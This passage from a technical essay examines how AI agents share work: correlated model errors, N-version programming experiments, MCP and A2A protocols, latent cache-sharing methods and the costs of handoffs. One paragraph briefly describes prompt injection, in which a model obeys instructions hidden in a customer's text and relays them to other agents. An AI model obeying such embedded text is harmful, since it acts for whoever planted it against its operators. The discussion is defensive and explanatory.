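Correlation between checkers' misses matters more as the checkers get better. If two checkers each miss one fault in a thousand, a correlation of 0.5 makes them both miss the same fault 500 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

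Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. These aren't values of *ρ*, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, but they show that a second model often confirms the first one's mistake.

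Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. In the larger set of models, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each added about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they had different makers and architectures. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations could explain this, and they cite work from 2025 that translated one model's representations into another's. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of it, because accurate models that all give the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

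Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If 15 models made errors independently and were each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

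A component that reviews another's work may have the same biases. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from elsewhere if the answer matches an error it already tends to make. A reviewer with the same base model as the writer would often tend to make the same errors.

### Human programmers make the same mistakes too

Software engineers once hoped for the independence that AI developers seem to lack. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voter picks the majority output. This works well if the teams make different mistakes.

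The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent.

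Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student overlooked the 180-degree case. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved both universities, so having the same teacher didn't explain them. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for this program, but they didn't claim that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the technique objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

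Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. When these programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

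The excess was less than fourfold, compared with tenfold for the students, but this doesn't show that AI agents are more independent, because the prediction depends heavily on how often each program fails. For the 13 Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, where fewer than 3 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Ron and colleagues argue that voting is still useful. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. But much of that drop comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 put together, which averaged about 173 failures each. The researchers also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. However, 10,296 of those groups contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed by themselves, which guarantees a perfect record.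 Voting protects poorly against a mistake that many programs share, though it works well against one bad program.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), separates sharing a model from sharing a prompt. Twelve models attempted 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. The average program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time, and groups of five reached 91 per cent by voting. This gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given.

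Voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible improvement when all five programs came from the same model, and 42 per cent when they all came from the same style of prompt, hardly less than with mixed prompts. Varying the prompt seems to do very little to diversify mistakes in code, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions and Drexler listed prompting in 2023 among the ways to make capable models diverse. Agents that share weights but have different roles are therefore a poor source of second opinions.

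The difference between software and AI is therefore one of degree. Programmers who have never met still share misconceptions, and so do models from different companies. But two AI components often share all their weights, which gives them more in common than two human teams can have. Sharing weights is also the cheapest and most convenient option in AI, whereas software companies get separate authors for their services without trying.

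Ordinary services also rely on independence, though less than a voting system does. The bookshop has one payment service and one stock service, not three of each. Separating the two protects the bookshop because they run different code and so usually fail for different reasons. If one model does both jobs, a bad update to it can break both at once, however carefully the company separates the surrounding programs. Shared weights weaken fault isolation more than they weaken any of the other reasons engineers had for dividing software.

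### Separation within shared weights

Some evidence suggests that a shared network doesn't always mix everything in it. Mixture-of-experts networks have separate blocks that save computation, but these blocks are weak evidence of modules in the software sense. Training determines what each block does, and the design doesn't require a block to match a subject that a person would recognise.

Han and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found neurons that matter for some kinds of task and hardly at all for others. This can be consistent with emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code changed answers on unrelated topics, if skills are fairly separate in a network while general dispositions, such as whether to help or harm the user, are shared. A model could then store chemistry apart from Greek and still become hostile in both after bad training in one. As far as the published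 accounts of emergent misalignment show, no one has tested this directly. A useful test would be to check whether insecure-code training changes the neurons that Han and colleagues identified.

Developers can also create separation deliberately. Training an adapter for one variant leaves the others unchanged, but it can still change that variant's behavior broadly, since small adapters are enough to produce emergent misalignment. Gradient routing lets developers choose which weights each training example can change, so they can try to collect a dangerous ability in one part of the network and then delete that part. They have to decide before training which ability to isolate, much as Parnas's programmers had to guess which design decisions would change. A disposition that nobody anticipated could end up anywhere in the network.

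Similar representations can also make components easier to connect. Two networks that have them may need only a small trained connection, whereas two software services need an agreed format before they can exchange data. Researchers test this by "stitching", or joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checking whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable. Success would make it easier to build systems out of existing models, which would favour Drexler's forecast, but the same similarity would make the parts more likely to fail together.

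A company that wants cheap components that make different mistakes has some choice of models. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the pair of models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69 per cent of the possible improvement in groups of five. But the most reliable pair overall, at 97 per cent, did slightly worse than GPT-OSS alone, at 98 per cent. A developer would have to measure the overlap in failures on the actual task before paying for a second model.

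## Natural language and internal states as interfaces

A company that picks models from different makers, so that their mistakes overlap less, still has to get those models to work together. Software services exchange typed calls, where the interface fixes the name and type of each piece of data. Language models can also send each other ordinary sentences, and some can exchange their internal states directly. The choice of interface affects how easily a developer can replace one component without changing the others.

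### One refund, requested two ways

Suppose a customer of the bookshop orders three books and the second one arrives damaged. If the shop runs on services, the support program sends the payment service a call such as *refund(order: 48213, item: 2, pence: 1000)*. The interface requires all three fields and accepts only whole numbers.

If the shop uses AI agents, the support agent might instead write, "The second book in order 48213 arrived damaged, please refund the customer." That leaves open how much to refund, whether to include postage and whether to wait for the book to come back. "Second" could mean second on the invoice or second to arrive.

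| Situation | Typed call | Message in English |
|---|---|---|
| The sender leaves out the item | The payment service returns an error | The payment agent may ask, look it up or guess |
| The sender writes "ten pounds" instead of 1000 | The payment service returns an error | The payment agent understands |
| The sender names the wrong book | The wrong refund goes through | The wrong refund goes through, unless the agent notices a conflict with the rest of the message |
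| The customer wants half the money as store credit | The interface has no field for this | The payment agent understands, and can do it if it has the tools |

Typed interfaces also let some mistakes through. If one program numbers the books from one and the other numbers them from zero, every call has the right form, but every customer is refunded for the wrong book. But a malformed call fails every time, so the first test usually catches it, while an ambiguous sentence might work 199 times and then lead to a wrong refund on the 200th without an error message.

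*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) illustrates such a misreading with one model that writes code and another that writes prose. The coding model's message specifies where to insert some text but doesn't make clear that a certain symbol separates paragraphs, so the writing model puts the text in the wrong place.

### How language makes division easier

Like software services, agents built with different frameworks at first needed an interface agreed in advance. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers had to write custom code for each pair of agents, and these connections took more work than the agents themselves.

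Language removes much of this work. An agent that can process English can use another agent's answer, or ask it which book the customer meant, even if nobody designed the two to work together. If the payment team renames *pence* to *amount_pence*, programs that send the old name fail until someone edits them, but a language model will usually work out what the new name means. This strengthens two of the reasons for dividing software, reuse and independent change. A bookshop could replace its support agent with another company's and leave the payment agent alone.

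The same tolerance hides mistakes. If the payment team changes *pence* to *amount* and starts counting in pounds, a conventional program fails at once because the field name is wrong. An agent might match the new name to the old one and request a refund of £1,000 instead of £10.

### What messages omit and what they let in

A sender has to decide what to put in a message, often without knowing what the receiver needs. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) gave one model a document and another model a question about it, without showing the question to the first model. Text messages worked well on two simple artificial tasks, where the document contained only a few obviously important facts. They did much worse on long documents, because the sender couldn't tell which details would matter. This test is harder for text messages than most products would be, since a developer would normally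 give the sender the question too. But the problem remains whenever one agent summarises something before anyone knows what the summary is for.

Messages in natural language also mix data with instructions. In a typed call, the customer's complaint sits in its own field, and the payment service stores it without acting on it. A language model receives the developer's instructions, another agent's request and the customer's words as one sequence of tokens. If the customer's words look like an instruction, the model may follow them. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and user data separately. Developers can label the customer's words as data and train the model to respect the label. This makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out, because the model still has to interpret the label. Each agent that handles outside text can also pass such instructions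 on to the next agent.

### Typed structure around free text

The two main agent protocols combine natural-language and structured interfaces. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how an agent uses tools and data sources. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The model uses the description to choose a tool, and conventional software can check the call against the schema. The June 2025 revision added structured tool output and a way for a server to request missing information from the user (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

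MCP's July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to store earlier messages from the same client. Every request now includes its protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to connect two calls, it issues a reference that the client passes back as an ordinary argument. Context that used to be implicit is now in a visible field. Any copy of a server can also answer any request, so operators can spread traffic across many copies with simple equipment (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). Operators can therefore scale servers separately, which is one of the classic reasons for dividing software into services.

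The revision also broke existing code. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* described the effect on advertising companies. Agents may tolerate changes in wording, but the typed layer around them is as rigid as any other software interface.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the four kinds of object it defines:

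- An agent card lists an agent's skills, its address and how to log in.
- A task has an identification number and one of nine states, such as working, completed, rejected or waiting for input.
- A message contains parts, each of which holds text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

The protocol enforces rules about these objects. For example, a program that sends a message to a finished task gets a specific error. But the request itself can be free text, such as "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" in Ghumare's sample code. A2A can deliver that sentence and report when the task ends, but it doesn't check the route. An agent that overlooked a toll road would still mark the task as completed. The agent card has the same limitation, because its list of skills includes descriptions and sample requests that Ghumare compares to product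 copy.

Companies already use A2A in products. Huawei has adopted it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps, and the major cloud platforms support it. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations that support the protocol, though some of them may not have built anything with it.

### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque, so they can collaborate without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This is Parnas's information hiding applied to agents. Latent communication instead gives one model direct access to another's internal numbers.

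Researchers have tried passing three kinds of internal state. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before it does anything else. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one of the model's layers outputs for a token, and it also reflects the tokens that came before. A key-value cache, or KV cache, comes from attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. In each attention layer, every token *j* has a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ, which are also lists of numbers. To process token *i*, the model computes

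output*ᵢ* = *a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ᵢᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where the weights *a* add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose keys better match what token *i* is looking for. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the cache. A model that receives another's cache can draw on the text behind it without processing that text.

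Passing internal states instead of text saves time because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate a reply one token at a time. A token can also carry less information than a hidden state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of latent communication, Liu (2026) puts the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times. But a message can contain many tokens, and Liu warns that a larger state doesn't necessarily contain more useful information.

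### Cache-to-Cache

Cache-to-Cache, or C2C, lets one model add to another's cache. Both models process the same question. A trained network called a fuser then computes a correction from the two caches, layer by layer, and adds it to the receiving model's cache. The fuser also learns which layers to leave unchanged. Both language models keep their original weights.

In the main experiments by Fu and colleagues, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. It answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, including a set in Chinese. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the other model, text messages on the general-knowledge test averaged 80 tokens, and each question took 1.6 seconds, compared with about 0.45 seconds for C2C. The table gives average scores over the four tests and includes two controls.

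| How Qwen3-0.6B answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| Alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| With a text message from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
| With C2C, connected to a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| With C2C, connected to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

C2C scored more than five points higher than text exchange, but most of its gain didn't come from the other model's knowledge. Connecting the receiver to a copy of itself raised its score by 9.5 points, and using a different model added only 1.5 more. The comparison also favours C2C because its fuser was trained on up to 500,000 examples, while the models that exchanged text weren't trained to do so. The fuser had 478 million weights, nearly as many as the receiver.

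The speed advantage is more convincing, since the sending model doesn't have to write a message. Fu and colleagues also tested C2C on models of up to 14 billion weights. They found that C2C, like text, can mislead the receiving model when the sending model has misunderstood the question.

### LatentMAS and a second test of it

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes text from everything except the final answer. Its system, LatentMAS, needs no training. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run on the same model. Normally, a model picks a token and uses that token's embedding as its next input. The first three agents instead take the last layer's hidden state, multiply it by a matrix that makes it resemble an embedding, and feed it back in, for up to 80 steps. The system then puts each agent's key-value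 cache in front of the next agent's.

Zou and colleagues tested five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion weights on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine and programming. LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text. It generated 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens and was more accurate, by an average of 2.8 per cent in the four-agent chain and 4.6 per cent in another arrangement.

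A second study casts doubt on the accuracy result. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the four-agent chain on seven of the same tests. With both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the chain was more accurate using text than using LatentMAS on every test, 14 comparisons in all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B on the five hardest tests.

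| Test | Text, Zou and colleagues | LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues | Text, Zhang and colleagues | LatentMAS, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 80.5 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.5 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 74.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 46.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 46.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 53.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 36.6 |

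On the first three tests, the two teams got almost the same scores for LatentMAS, but their scores for the text system differed by 9 to 14 points. LatentMAS's original advantage may therefore largely reflect a weak text system. Zhang and colleagues allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens on the programming tests, while Zou and colleagues allowed only 4,096, which could explain part of the difference on those tests. Both teams used the same limit on the science test. Each mathematics test has only 30 problems, so those scores are less reliable.

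Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival latent method, KITE, so they had a reason to want LatentMAS to do poorly, but not to want text to do well. KITE sends the cache from a single layer, which cuts the volume by a factor of 28 to 36. It was more accurate than LatentMAS in every comparison, so much of what LatentMAS sends seems to be useless or even harmful to the receiver. But text beat KITE in 10 of the 14 Qwen3 comparisons. LatentMAS was still faster than text in the second test, running 1.2 to 4.8 times as fast on Qwen3-8B, with the smallest gains on mathematics.

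### Smaller adapters and different contexts

C2C matches the two models' caches token by token, so both models have to process the same text. This limitation matters more for agents than for quiz questions, because agents usually have different documents, which is why they need to communicate.

*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) addresses both this and the size of the fuser. Its adapter compresses keys and values together into a short list of numbers, then expands that list into a correction to the receiver's cache. The tests used four sets of multiple-choice questions and the same pair of small Qwen models as Fu and colleagues. The 956 MB C2C fuser raised the receiver's average score from 23.6 to 29.1 per cent. A 13 MB Latent Cache Flow adapter raised it to 31.3 per cent, and a 107 MB one to 32.9. A 331 MB version did worse than the 107 MB one, so a wider channel didn't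 always help.

A second version, for agents with different documents, summarises the sender's whole cache in a fixed-size block. Rossi and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs and the answer depends on two of them. They gave each of two copies of Qwen3-0.6B five paragraphs, including one of those two.

| What the answering model received | Exact answers | Time to first token |
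|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 14 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 18 ms |
| Its own five and a text message of up to 50 tokens | 18.8% | 250 ms |
| Its own five and a text message of up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 410 ms |
| Its own five and a cache summary | 25.3% | 48 ms |

The cache summary did better than giving the model all ten paragraphs. It can't have contained more information than the paragraphs, so some of the gain must come from elsewhere. A likely source is the adapter's training on HotpotQA questions, which may have taught the receiver how to answer them. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully separate this effect from that of the summary. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the text system on the same questions. They also haven't tested the method on larger models.

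### Bandwidth, readability and replaceable parts

Internal states are large. Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026), in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured LatentMAS on Qwen3-4B and found that it passed on 144 to 296 MiB of cache per question. That is about 150 kilobytes for each token position, while the token itself takes up a few bytes as text. On a single chip, this hardly matters because the next agent can use the cache where it is. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 144 MiB takes 1.2 seconds. Liu expresses the condition for saving time as

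*t*(saved) > *t*(setup) + *S*/*B* + *t*(align) + *t*(inject),

where *S* is the size of the state, *B* is the bandwidth of the connection, and the last two terms are the time needed to convert the state and insert it into the receiver. Latent communication therefore works best between components that run close together.

It also works best between components that are closely related.

| Method | Models at the two ends | Preparation |
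|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The same model | None |
| KITE | The same model | A short run to choose the layer |
| KVComm | The same model, or two fine-tuned from one base | A short run to choose the layers |
| Cache-to-Cache | May differ | Training a fuser for each pair |
| Latent Cache Flow | May differ, but tested only on small Qwen models | Training an adapter for each pair |

Sending states in both directions between every pair of ten different models would take 90 fusers, and Fu and colleagues call finding a more efficient way an open problem. Liu describes one attempt, Vision Wormhole, which translates every model's states into a common format so that each model needs only its own translator. All of these methods require access to the models' internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface don't normally provide.

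Changing the model can also change which internal states an agent has to send. Qwen3.5 has layers that keep a running summary of the text instead of keys and values for every token, so a method that passes only the KV cache loses part of the model's state. Liao and colleagues had to build a new version of LatentMAS for Qwen3.5. It was 1.2 to 2.8 times as fast as exchanging text, and was sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. In Parnas's terms, the storage format is a design decision that a module should hide. If two agents exchange English, either one's model can be replaced regardless of how it stores its state, although the new model may interpret the same words differently.

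Another advantage of text is that people can read it, which matters for debugging and oversight. An engineer who finds that the wrong customer got a refund can look through the agents' messages for the misunderstanding, but can't read a cache directly. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that converts the internal steps into text, but the engineer has to trust the conversion. Liu suggests sending a short readable message together with the internal state, and notes that someone would have to make sure the two agree.

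Latent communication makes passing work between components more efficient, which removes one of the main drawbacks of dividing a system. But it does so by tying each component to the other's internals, so developers lose much of the freedom to change one component alone. The resulting system is therefore closer to a single large network with several stages than to a set of services.

Passing internal states between models seems so far to be confined to research. Liu's survey, which covers work up to 15 July 2026, lists real-world deployment among the open problems, and the experiments described here all used question sets and open models of modest size. A company could be using the technique between its own models without announcing it. Companies that serve language models routinely store caches so that a model needn't process the same prompt twice, but Liu counts this separately because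 it saves computation without sending a new message. The most likely first users are companies that run many copies of one model on shared hardware, where the agents are already least separate.

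## What dividing a task between agents costs and gains

A network call between software services takes some time. When one agent hands work to another, some of the first agent's work can also be lost, even if the message is accurate. Suppose an agent at the bookshop is choosing a supplier of gift boxes. It rejects the cheapest one, whose boxes arrived crushed last year, and writes "Use supplier B" to the next agent without giving the reason. The second agent, whose instructions say to keep costs down, finds the cheaper supplier and switches.

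A failed network call usually produces an error, and the caller can try again. Resending a message from one agent to another doesn't restore information the message left out. Typed calls between services also omit information, but a programmer chose their fields in advance, so every call omits the same things. In a handoff between agents, a language model selects what to include each time, so the omissions can vary. Agents that exchange internal states might lose less information, but they would then depend on each other's internals.

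### Facts that workers read and don't report

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* by planting contradictions in collections of business documents. They changed a figure in some documents but not others, creating 73 conflicts across 11 collections. Agents then had to write a report on anything suspicious. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did this in three ways, at about the same cost.

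| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Report writer received both | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead agent may delegate | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead agent must delegate all reading | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When delegation was forced, the workers together read more of the conflicting figures but passed on both figures for only 35.2 per cent of the pairs they had read. The result depended on how the documents were split. When one worker read both figures, the team flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, while single agents flagged 22.5 per cent of the same ones. When different workers read the two figures, neither had a reason to think its own revenue figure was important, and the team flagged 10.0 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 18.9 per cent for single agents.

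Optional delegation did best, but delegation may not be the reason. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both figures for only one conflict in 146. Haiku, by contrast, always created workers, and its detection rate rose from 15.8 per cent when it worked alone to 30.1 per cent with them.

### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect handoffs to hurt. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the message that a second agent would get instead. The message is computed from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that processing can't add information about *Y*:

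*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the lowest error rate anyone could reach from *C* is no higher than the lowest from *M*. The proof is simple. Someone who has *C* can write the message *M* and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it, so *C* allows every strategy that *M* allows.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models may overlook a fact in the middle of a long document, so a short message might be more useful to them than the full text. The inequality also doesn't account for the work of extracting an answer. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so the message "89 × 97" adds no information, but it saves the recipient some arithmetic. The theorem therefore can't settle which arrangement does better when thinking time is limited.

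Tran and Kiela tested that on four models, using questions that require combining several facts. They capped the number of thinking tokens, the units of text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. In the sequential team, a planner split each question into steps, a series of agents worked through them, and another agent combined the results. The table gives average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

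| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Team with separate roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. Above that, the single agent clearly beat the sequential team, but its lead over debate and separate roles nearly vanished at the largest budget. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 to 5 points higher with debate than alone at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering closed much of that gap.

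The token budgets were upper limits, and Gemini often used much less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning per question as a single agent and about 500 as a sequential team. Even so, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the team got right. Qwen3-30B used a similar number of tokens in both setups, and the corresponding figures were 96 and 60. The teams considered more people and places but tended to drift from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, Gemini's team had written down the right answer but left it out of its final answer.

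The researchers also damaged the text that Qwen3 worked from. The single agent stayed ahead when the damage was mild, but the sequential team did better when the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with a mask symbol or random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the team ahead, so a longer context alone wasn't enough to favour it in this test.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

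Those questions don't require an agent to act, look at the result and decide what to do next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested tasks that do in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements, which were a single agent and four kinds of team. In the independent team, agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs. The other teams had a central coordinator, a debate among equals, or both. The table shows each team's score relative to the single agent's.

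| Task | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. The planning tasks did not have separate parts like these. For example, an agent can make a stone wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. One team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

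Kim and colleagues conclude that additional agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The results in the table fit this only loosely. The best team still beat the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9 per cent, and some teams did much worse than the single agent where it scored about 32 per cent. The six sets of tasks also differ in many other ways. The researchers' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back, but it predicted scores poorly for a kind of task that wasn't in its data.

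It isn't entirely clear whether the token budgets were equal. The paper reports a total of about 4,800 reasoning tokens for every arrangement, but also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Those multiples match the differences in the number of turns, which averaged 7 for the single agent and 44 for the most elaborate team. If the totals were equal, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and that team had about 110, so much of the harm may have come from limiting how much each agent could reason per turn.

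### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from token use, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. On average, single agents failed 53.4 per cent of tasks and independent teams 63.0 per cent, or 1.2 times as many. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success by itself once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

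A coordinator that checked the agents' work helped most with omissions, in which an agent failed to use something already established. Omissions occurred in about 16 to 25 per cent of cases at baseline and in 8.3 per cent with the coordinator. But the team with both a coordinator and direct discussion had the most coordination failures, at 12.4 per cent.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted failures in agent teams into 14 types in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counts the labels in their data from 1,642 runs in seven agent frameworks. Specification failures appeared in 58.1 per cent of runs, misalignment in 53.3 per cent and verification failures in 55.2 per cent, and many runs had more than one kind.

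Only the second group, misalignment, needs more than one agent, since a single agent can also disregard its instructions or skip a check. The gift boxes are an example of misalignment. In a team, the other two groups can make misalignment worse, because a vague brief leaves more for the second agent to guess, and without a check nobody notices a wrong guess. He estimates that about one brief in sixteen goes wrong, although almost all the evidence for that rate comes from one framework.

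Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, deliberately introduced faults into a system that works out sales tax on cross-border purchases. The system mostly recovered when an agent timed out or a tool was briefly unavailable. A false record in the correct format passed the automatic checks and did more damage. It lowered accuracy in every arrangement of agents, and most in those that divided the task most finely. Software services can also pass on plausible wrong data, but a worker agent with a narrow view of the case has few other facts that could expose the mistake.

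### A task with forty steps

Dividing a task can still be worthwhile if agents get worse as their contexts fill up. Suppose a task has 40 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent succeeds at 99 per cent of steps for its first ten steps and at 97 per cent after that. Working alone, it completes the task with probability

0.99¹⁰ × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Four agents who each start fresh and do ten steps avoid the decline but need three handoffs. If each handoff succeeds 95 per cent of the time, their chance of success is 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.95³, or about 57 per cent. At 80 per cent, it falls to about 34 per cent, slightly worse than one agent's. The two approaches break even when each handoff succeeds about 82 per cent of the time.

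| Arrangement | Handoffs | Success if handoffs work 95% of the time | Success if they work 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | 36% | 36% |
| Two agents, 20 steps each | 1 | 42% | 36% |
| Four agents, 10 steps each | 3 | 57% | 34% |
| Eight agents, 5 steps each | 7 | 47% | 14% |

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) turned this trade-off into a general model. It measures each risk as −ln(probability of success), so that risks add where probabilities multiply. The attention tax is the extra risk at a step because the agent's context is full, and the handoff tax is the risk added by passing work on. In the example, the single agent's attention tax is ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.0204 on each of 30 steps, or 0.61 in total. Three handoffs add 0.15 if each works 95 per cent of the time and 0.67 if each works 80 per cent of the time.

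Now suppose that risk rises steadily, by *λ* for every token in the context. Each step adds *k* tokens, each handoff note is *s* tokens long, and each handoff costs *h*. Handing over after every step then beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*).

The paper illustrates this with an agent that checks a ledger, where *h* = 0.02, *λ* = 0.000005, *k* = 400 and *s* = 300. The formula gives 21.5, so dividing the task becomes worthwhile at 22 transactions. Even then, handing over after every transaction is wasteful. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), or four to five here. If a full context does no harm, *λ* is zero and there is no crossover, as Tran and Kiela conclude.

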